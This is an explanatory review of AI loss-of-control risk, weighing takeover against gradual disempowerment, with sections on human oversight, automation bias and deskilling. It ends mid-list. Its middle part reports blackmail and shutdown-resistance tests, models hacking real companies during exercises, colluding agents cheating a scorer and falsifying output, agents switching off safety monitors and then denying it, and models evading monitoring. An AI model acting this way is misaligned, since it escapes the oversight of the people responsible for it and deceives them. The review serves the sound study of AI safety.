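People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handled about 310. People reviewed roughly 211 of those, up from 89, while the number that no colleague reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The review-cost model would predict this pattern when checking becomes the most demanding step.

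He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have been doing a good job, but some flaws take years to matter, and these measures would miss them. The company had also adopted AI enthusiastically and put no limit on AI spending, so others may change more slowly. The study is strong evidence that the company delegated much of its checking, but it doesn't show that its engineers could no longer fix the code.

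Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks at public AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, the same as before coding agents existed. For changes made with AI, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after an adjustment for differences between contributors. Among the heaviest automators, called "fleet operators" in the paper, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

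*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that human review held up better across 718 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Reviewers were still catching problems, and their care limited how much output rose. That limit gives a firm in a hurry a reason to do what the company in He and colleagues' study did.

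### Checking a machine's advice

Keeping a person involved in a decision helps only if that person can tell good advice from bad. Automation bias makes this harder, because it can lead people to follow a wrong instruction or miss a problem that the machine did not flag.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator. The gauges were always right. Some students also had a computer that usually alerted them when something needed attention. When the computer missed a problem, they responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When its recommendation contradicted the gauges, they followed it about two-thirds of the time.

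A later experiment with doctors is more troubling, because students in a simulator have little training and little at stake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped a good deal, but the figure for the most experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to 46%. A real system would presumably err less often, but that might make its errors harder to catch, because doctors would have less reason to look for them.

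Other radiologists have relied on AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists predictions about chest X-rays from an AI system that was more accurate than most of them. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. This counts against the idea that people simply defer to machines.

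Frequent overruling of a machine is better evidence that people act independently than that they keep effective control, because they may overrule it when it is right. Suppose an AI system is right in 95 of 100 cases, and a doctor overrules 10% of its good advice and 40% of its bad advice. If each overruling turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one, the doctor corrects two mistakes and adds 9.5, so accuracy falls from 95% to 87.5%. The doctor is fairly independent and overrules bad advice more often than good, but the hospital would get better results without this check. Supporters of handing decisions to AI could use such results to argue for removing people, while someone worried about rare disasters could reply that average accuracy doesn't measure how serious the two corrected mistakes were.

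### Losing the skill to check

In the examples so far, people had the knowledge they needed and sometimes failed to use it. They may also lose that knowledge, or never gain it.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The doctors still did some examinations without it. The share of unassisted examinations in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system arrived to 22.4% in the three months after. If the AI caused this fall, experienced doctors got worse in only three months. However, the researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain part of it.

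In a randomized experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most early in their careers, to complete tasks with a set of programming tools they did not know. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. The assistant did not make people significantly faster overall, and some who asked it for explanations learned well. The experiment covered a single short session, so it can't show the effects over a career. But it supports Catalini and colleagues' worry that firms which automate junior work will run out of people able to judge senior work.

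*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses such findings to argue that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them. Users have to get a job done while overseeing the agent, approving steps that arrive faster than anyone can study them. They adopt shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the practice that would help them notice when a shortcut fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases but gives them little practice in handling them.

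Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well and train the next version on it. If tired users approve confident summaries without reading them, training will favor such summaries, which are even easier to approve unread. This can happen without any developer intending it. Christiano's whimper scenario has a similar gap between measured and real success, but here the thing being measured is human oversight.

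They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and asks for permission along the way. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because a tired user may not read them and a fluent but wrong explanation can increase trust.

The weakest part of the argument is the loop, which is described only as "potential" and not measured. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often also suggests that some people develop better habits with practice. A company could test this by planting known errors in an agent's work, a safeguard that Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Experienced users' growing trust would look like skill if they approved work faster but still caught as many planted errors, and like declining vigilance if they caught fewer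 every month.

### Conversations with Claude

People also consult AI about decisions in their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website from one week in December 2025. The team included Anthropic researchers and two people who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper.

The study counts a conversation as disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the study mostly measured the potential for these harms. An AI model first screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

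Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Some of these users believed that spies or relatives were conspiring against them, and Claude told them they were right. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

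Evidence of actual harm was rarer still. About one conversation in 2,100 showed signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief, and about one in 5,600 that someone had acted against their own values. Some users sent a partner a message that Claude had written and came back with regret, making remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". These rates are probably underestimates, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at 100 million conversations a day, even a low rate of severe potential for distorting reality would produce about 76,000 cases daily.

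A separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations suggests that the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why; people may have changed how they used Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users also rated conversations with disempowering potential more favorably than others, which fits Mitchell and colleagues' warning about treating approval as a measure of success.

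The study covers one company's product and analyzes each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether a person slowly stops making decisions over a year. Its definition also differs from what loss of control means in this debate. By its standard, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost nothing important. That is reasonable for an individual traveler, but a navy whose officers had all lost the skill might be helpless if an enemy jammed the signal. People could be well informed and true to their values in every conversation and still live in a country where their choices no longer affected anything.

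### Taking decisions back

Some organizations have removed people and then brought them back. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. The same year, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision to cut 45 call center jobs, which it had made after introducing an AI voice system. The bank admitted it had misjudged its needs, and the workers' union said calls had been increasing.

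These cases show that companies sometimes reverse delegation without a law or a disaster forcing them to. They were also among the easiest cases to reverse, because customers complained quickly, the companies were losing something they cared about, and many people could still answer customers' calls. A grid company that dismissed its engineers ten years ago could not rehire them so easily, and the farmers the national bank turned away might have nobody to complain to.

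No study yet shows that a whole society has lost the ability to take back decisions it gave to AI. The colonoscopy doctors might recover their skills with practice, and the company in He and colleagues' study could hire more reviewers or ask for fewer pull requests. To show that a loss of control is irreversible, a study would have to document a serious attempt to restore human control that failed for a reason more lasting than cost or inconvenience. Adoption surveys can't provide this evidence because they don't measure how many firms could stop using AI.

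A grid company could run a small version of the test by switching off its AI system once a year and timing how long its staff took to restore normal service. If they needed an hour in the first year and a week in the tenth, the company would have measured its loss of control directly. A country could not safely do the same with its banks, hospitals and army all at once, though their dependence on each other might make the change irreversible. If a country tried to take its decisions back and failed, researchers still could not know that it would always fail.

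## Evidence that AI systems act against human wishes

An AI system can act against human wishes without trying to take over. Suppose the operators of a power grid tell its AI to leave one substation alone. If the AI uses the substation anyway to meet its target, it is exceeding its permission. If it carries on after they order it to stop, it is resisting correction. If it shows them false readings, it is hiding its conduct. If it also collects passwords and copies itself so that nobody can ever remove it, it is seeking lasting power.

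Researchers now have plenty of evidence of AI systems exceeding their permission, some evidence of systems resisting correction or hiding their conduct, and almost none of systems seeking lasting power. Only the last of these is takeover behavior. The others would make a takeover easier, but a system might do any of them just to complete its current task.

### Blackmail and shutdown tests in 2025

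In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and any conflict between the model's goal and the firm's, the blackmail almost disappeared.

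Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, gave models a series of easy math problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When it was told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100 runs.

Both experiments are evidence of resistance to correction, but critics found them contrived. Lynch and colleagues had deliberately ruled out less harmful options, and they acknowledged that placing the information about the affair next to the news of the replacement may have suggested blackmail to the model. They knew of no such case in real use. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs when it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it stated that it was being tested.

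Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the models Palisade tested were confused about which instruction mattered more, finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they told the models plainly that shutdown came first, and the resistance stopped. That explains much of Palisade's result, though perhaps not all. Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025), reported interference in up to 97% of runs for some models and instructions, even when the instructions told the model not to interfere.

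In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, criticized this research more broadly. They compared it to the ape language studies of the 1970s, whose researchers read too much into striking anecdotes.

Later models did much better on the blackmail test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in this test. But developers can train against a test they know about, so this result is better evidence that they can remove a known fault than that their models will behave well in a new situation.

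### Claude in real computer systems

Earlier evidence came from staged scenarios, but in 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe.

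The models differed in how they treated the evidence that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped attacking when it realized its mistake, but it carried on in most of the reruns that Anthropic tried afterwards.
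- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database.

Mythos 5 also looked for cryptocurrency to pay for something its plan required. According to the power-seeking argument, an agent will look for resources in this way, but here the cryptocurrency was for a single exercise.

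Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), largely accepted such statements and treated the cases as closer to operational failures. Anthropic later tested this explanation by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged about 1% of it to be real. When the researchers strengthened the signs that the target was real, the model acknowledged them more often but carried on about as much as before. It abandoned its route of attack only when a message explicitly stated that the system was on the public internet.

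Anthropic now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning, which made the models explain away inconvenient evidence, and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm in order to finish a task. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the exercise.

This conclusion fits the models' actions well. It is a little less secure for their reports of their own reasoning, because Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers told it that no operator would read them, and in 13% otherwise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is investigating the four cases independently.

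Other companies' models have done similar things. Meta confirmed one intrusion during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed three, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). An intrusion alone is weak evidence about a model's motive, but because several companies' models have done this, it is hard to attribute the behavior to one company's training.

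The UK's AI Security Institute saw unauthorized actions in tests where it had deliberately given models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that one of these models was Mythos 5. Another was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which took two such actions. The institute had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, which OpenAI reports as a possible contributing cause. Unclear instructions partly excuse the models' behavior here, as they did in Palisade's experiment.

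### OpenAI's research agents

Unlike the Claude cases, the break-in at Hugging Face involved many agents working together. OpenAI had given the agents very difficult hacking exercises to attempt in isolation from one another. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the exercises they discussed came from those 198.

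*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes findings by METR and Redwood Research that about 1,200 agents used a message board to help each other cheat and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents found a way to produce the answers within hours. They kept going for days to learn how to fool the automatic scorer, which they expected to reject answers obtained by cheating.

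The agents had misunderstood the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found the answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

The agents tried to hide their cheating by making it look legitimate. More than 7% of the records that the investigators examined contained deliberately falsified output, although all of these came from tasks that a reader could easily recognize as tests. The deception was nearly always aimed at the scorer and only rarely seemed intended to deceive people. One of the worst examples was a misleading description attached to a harmful code change.

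This incident also came closer than any other to the pursuit of power. Some agents stopped reasoning about their exercise and began collecting access and credentials that might help the group, which they called a "swarm" or "collective". Others agreed to end their runs early to gather information for the group. An agent that had hesitated to attack a real company went ahead after another agent posted its approval. But some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

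OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior to four habits: cheating for reward, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. By this account, the agents sought access to pass a test, and nobody has reported that they planned to keep it afterwards. Even so, the group gathered power that no single agent needed, and its lack of a long-term aim might be little reassurance to an operator trying to remove the agents.

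The outside investigation covered only July 7 to 13, although agents had been exchanging messages since May and gained control of part of OpenAI's own network on July 19. Three investigators spent six days at the company, according to the opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could not question the model behind most of the activity, and they had to rely on OpenAI's models to read many of the records.

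### Safety alerts switched off

Both companies' incidents happened in hacking exercises, which reward a model for breaking into things. Anthropic thinks the behavior it saw is unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI has found that its agents are over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such exercises when they run with the same instructions and surrounding software that its customers get.

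Models also exceed their permission in ordinary work. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes developers' reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and whole databases without authorization. In another case, a long-running model that OpenAI was using internally worked around a security check to complete its task. OpenAI says the model was open about this, both to the user and in its own reasoning.

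Two cases from October 2026 are harder to interpret, because the agents weakened the systems that were supposed to monitor them. On October 3, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent was repairing internal testing software. A user had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat service, and the agent applied the instruction to safety alerts as well and switched them off. The checks continued to run, but nobody received the warnings.

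On October 6, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor while adapting a program to match another one, and later told the programmer it had not. Radar Digital's *OpenAI agents disable internal safety mechanisms* (2026) reports that this agent and a second agent had both considered the need to preserve oversight but took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. According to Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), the Astra agent had also changed the test that checked for the monitor.

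AFP's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not know whether the agents did this because they followed instructions too rigidly or because they have some tendency to avoid monitoring, and that it had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off.

The innocent explanation fits the alerts quite well, since a safety alert on a chat service is a message. It fits the monitor less well, because the agent changed the check and then gave a false answer. But language models often misreport what they have done without intending to deceive, so a single false denial is not conclusive. If OpenAI reran the task many times and the agent removed the safety monitor much more often than other components of similar size, that would suggest it was avoiding oversight.

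### How far each case goes

| Case | Most serious behavior | Main limit of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blackmail tests, 2025 | Resisting correction | Staged, with few other options |
| Shutdown tests, 2025 | Resisting correction | Unclear instructions explain part of it |
| Claude in real systems | Exceeding permission | The models' own statements are a poor guide to motive |
| OpenAI's research agents | Hiding conduct, mostly from a scorer | Outsiders examined only one week |
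| OpenAI's October cases | Hiding conduct, if the denial was deliberate | Nobody has established the motive |

None of these cases demonstrates an attempt to gain lasting power. In February and March 2026, before these cases, METR looked for long-term power-seeking by AI systems at several AI companies and found none in training or in use, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary. METR warned that its methods had gaps. AiNews reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents had produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity but none at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming.

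The known cases are probably not a complete list, because companies can only report what they notice. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026, and that outside researchers discovered this before the company did. The list may be biased too, since a system that hid its conduct well would be less likely to appear on it.

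### Fewer violations and more suspicion

By several measures, newer models are better at staying within their limits. Anthropic puts models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a computer environment meant to contain them) and tests whether they will use credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When Anthropic recreated parts of the real incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

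OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the improvement has not been steady. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

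Models are also becoming harder to monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute found this trend across recent models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). When researchers told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out simulated sabotage unnoticed or deliberately do badly on a test, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The Astra tests measure what the model can do on request, so they don't show whether it would do these things without being told to.

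However, the same report describes one of the institute's tests in which an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that such suspicion makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict.

Models' suspicion that they are being tested could in principle account for the whole improvement. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 39% of the scenarios it believes are real and in none of those it suspects are tests. If it never suspects a test, testers will measure a rate of 39%. If a later version suspects a test in 92% of scenarios, they will measure about 3.1%, even though it is just as willing to break the rules when it believes a scenario is real.

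Claude Opus 4 behaved somewhat like this in the blackmail experiment. But suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while insisting that they were simulated, and in Anthropic's recreation of that case, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that always suspects a test might therefore be more reckless in the real world than one that treats every situation as real. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is an improvement in that test, but nobody yet knows how much of it carries over to real work.

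### Pleasing the grader

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were intensely focused on a scorer, and an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI suggests how training could produce such a focus. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward.

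An AI running a power grid will normally keep the lights on whether it aims to serve customers or only to score well for low outages. The two aims lead to different behavior only when the score is wrong, such as when a faulty meter records a blackout as normal service. Højmark and colleagues deliberately created this kind of mismatch between score and outcome.

The result comes from a single training run, and safety training might have changed it. A wish to please a grader is also much narrower than a wish for power. The researcher Ajeya Cotra has argued that wanting to please a grader could lead to seeking power, because a sufficiently capable model might permanently seize control of its own rewards. The agents at OpenAI looked for ways to tamper with their scorer, but only to pass the exercises they were given.

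### The October 2026 review

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published a review of 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They asked whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. Strategic deception had the broadest support, but it was often unclear whether a model was pursuing a goal or following a pattern suggested by an artificial prompt. The two studies of whether models could copy themselves and survive elsewhere had conflicting results. No study did well on whether its results would hold in the real world. The low rating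 is more significant because they chose the studies partly for their influence, which probably favored dramatic findings.

The review only covers models up to mid-2025, so it doesn't include the 2026 incidents. In those incidents, Claude and OpenAI's agents broke into real companies, so the review's main complaint no longer holds for some kinds of behavior. The case that AI systems will cheat and exceed their permission is now much stronger than "weakly plausible", though the case that they will try to preserve themselves has hardly changed.

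Situational awareness, a model's ability to understand its own circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible". That rating may still hold even though models now often suspect they are being tested, because a model that suspects a test almost every time may not be good at telling tests from reality. Mythos 5 failed to tell them apart when it mattered.

Uuk and colleagues also point out that realistic evidence of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to gather responsibly. Nobody should give a model a real chance to seize power just to see whether it would. The absence of such evidence is therefore only mildly reassuring, and how reassuring depends on how likely the tests were to reveal the problem.

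Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a lasting desire for power. If tests would expose that desire 90% of the time, a clean result should lower the estimate to about 1%. If the model would hide the desire until it could win, so that tests would expose it only 20% of the time, a clean result should lower the estimate only to about 8%. People who fear takeover expect a model to hide the desire, which is why they have changed their minds little even though models have so far acted recklessly without showing signs of seeking power.

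## How likely, how fast and how reversible each pathway is

Testing AI systems helps to estimate how likely a takeover is, but whether takeover is a greater danger than delegation also depends on how severe each would be, how soon it could happen and how much of the risk extra effort would remove. People who agree on most of these points can still rank the two dangers differently.

### A ranking with invented numbers

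Suppose the risk of an AI takeover is 2% a year for ten years and then zero, because by then developers know how to build AI that won't attempt one. The chance of getting through all ten years without a takeover is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the total risk is about 18%.

Suppose also that the risk of gradual disempowerment starts after the tenth year, because AI first has to spread through companies and governments, and is then 1% a year for forty years. A society that had avoided takeover would have a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of permanently losing its influence. The chance of avoiding takeover is 82%, so the risk as seen from today is 82% of 33%, or 27%.

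Takeover is therefore the greater danger over ten years, and delegation over fifty. Two people who accept every number here could still disagree about which danger is greater, simply because they are considering different time horizons.

Suppose society gets clear warnings and acts on them well enough to prevent three quarters of the yearly risk from delegation. The yearly risk then falls to 0.25% and the total risk from delegation to about 8%, which makes takeover the greater risk again.

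| | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First ten years | 18% | 0% |
| All fifty years | 18% | 27% |
| All fifty years, with good warnings | 18% | 8% |

Warnings much less effective than that would still change which total is larger. The two totals would be equal if the warnings prevented about 37% of the yearly risk.

The comparison so far treats both outcomes as equally bad. If takeover means extinction, someone who thinks comfortable powerlessness is half as bad would count the 27% as equivalent to a 13.5% risk of extinction. That person would consider takeover the greater danger even without any warnings.

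Halving the yearly takeover risk cuts the total takeover risk from 18% to just under 10%, but it lowers the combined risk of the two outcomes by only about six percentage points, because some societies that avoid a takeover gradually lose control later. Halving the yearly delegation risk lowers the combined risk by about 12 points, so if both reductions take the same effort, the work on delegation does twice as much good. That work could also wait ten years, provided that nothing essential is lost in the meantime, whereas the work on takeover could not.

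In practice, the risks would overlap, and heavy delegation might make a takeover easier, as it does in *AI 2027*.

### What the experts' numbers cover

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Fortune, 2026).

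According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), he called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about AI that might soon improve itself. His reasons are mostly about takeover, but his estimate is for extinction, so it leaves out a takeover that people survive and any gradual loss of influence that kills nobody.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He had earlier given a range of 10 to 20% for the next three decades, according to a Guardian article quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). The period matters because a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, but over thirty years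 is about 0.35% a year.

Surveys of larger groups usually merge the pathways. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for human extinction or severe disempowerment, according to EA Crux Project's *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Since the question combined the two outcomes, a researcher who feared people being killed by machines and one who feared a slow loss of influence could both have answered 20%.

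In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues also report answers to a version of the question limited to such outcomes resulting from a human inability to control AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Different researchers answered each version, so no individual necessarily gave inconsistent answers, but the gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on wording. Even "inability to control" doesn't separate the pathways, because it could describe either an AI that refuses to stop or a power grid that nobody understands.

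The EA Crux Project also lists a much lower estimate from a 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The tournament counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than 5,000 people remained, so the estimate excludes outcomes in which billions of people survive but have no power.

Surveys about delegation tend to leave out catastrophe. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) asked experts whether, by 2035, people would easily be able to control most decisions made with the help of technology. About 56% expected that they would not. This is little evidence of whether people would lose control permanently or suffer much for it. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) asked experts how people could become more resilient as AI spreads, and one respondent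 objected that the questions "seem premised on the continued existence of humans".

A few researchers compare the pathways. Critch thinks gradual loss is more likely to cause extinction than sudden loss, and Davidson thinks a general loss of human power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as the alternatives he fears. Carlsmith's estimate covers only takeover. A better survey would have separate questions about losing control to AI systems that resist and to those that don't, with a date for each, followed by one on how many people would survive. It would also need a rule for cases where one pathway leads to the other, such as counting the pathway that first made recovery impossible.

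### When it becomes too late

People could lose control long before anyone dies as a result. David Dalrymple until recently ran a British government research program on making AI provably safe. In a post that Amadori and colleagues quote, he put human extinction 10 to 20 years away, but an irrecoverable loss of control only one to five years away. He thought control would be lost through economic competition (the usual route to passive loss of control), "psychological parasitism" (presumably AI gaining a hold on people's minds), or both. If he was right, a government that waited for mass deaths before acting would be at least five years too late.

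Dalrymple has since become much more optimistic. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he puts the chance of doom below 5%, down from more than 70% in 2022. He changed his mind partly because recent models gave wise answers to questions he had long been asking AI models. This is weak evidence for anyone else, since he admits that he can't convey it to others.

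But in the same interview he calls the gradual disempowerment of biological humans "100% inevitable" over about a century. He doesn't think this is necessarily bad, because people can flourish without being in charge. His 5% therefore excludes an outcome that Kulveit and colleagues would call an existential catastrophe. It isn't directly comparable with Critch's much higher estimates, which use a different definition.

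Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, has moved the other way. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", Semafor reported, but he gave no number. His words could describe either pathway, though such a short timetable leaves little room for AI to displace people throughout the economy, the state and culture.

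The point of no return is the important date for anyone deciding when to act. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* defines it as the day when people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it significantly. It might come years before a visible takeover. For example, an AI that seized power in the ninth year might have become unstoppable in the fourth, when a company put it in charge of its own security.

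Delegation could also have an early point of no return. If the last engineers able to run a grid by hand retire in the eighth year, a program started in the eleventh year to preserve their skills will have nobody left to teach them. This weakens the case for waiting to address delegation until the risk of takeover has passed.

### Whether anyone would notice

Good warnings changed the order of the invented ranking, so it matters whether people would get any. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to measure a loss of collective control. Their report for RAND, an American policy research organization, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter whatever everyone else wants, and a decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every member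 to do so. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

Suppose the national bank's credit committee has five human members and decides by majority vote. Any three members can win a vote, and there are ten possible groups of three. If AI systems replace two members, only one of those groups is still entirely human. Replacing a third member looks no bigger than the first two replacements, but it leaves the humans unable to decide anything without an AI member's vote, while the three AI members can decide everything by themselves.

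All five members could stay human while an AI system chose which lending policies they saw. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. Counting votes would not detect it, and in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says it would be practically invisible because people would not know about the options that AI had excluded.

He recommends tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI makes. These trends are more informative together. If grid operators overrule their AI less often, the AI may simply have improved, but if they also spend less time on each decision, they may well have stopped checking its decisions.

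The signs of takeover are different. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. The institute, a think tank, lists seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without permission
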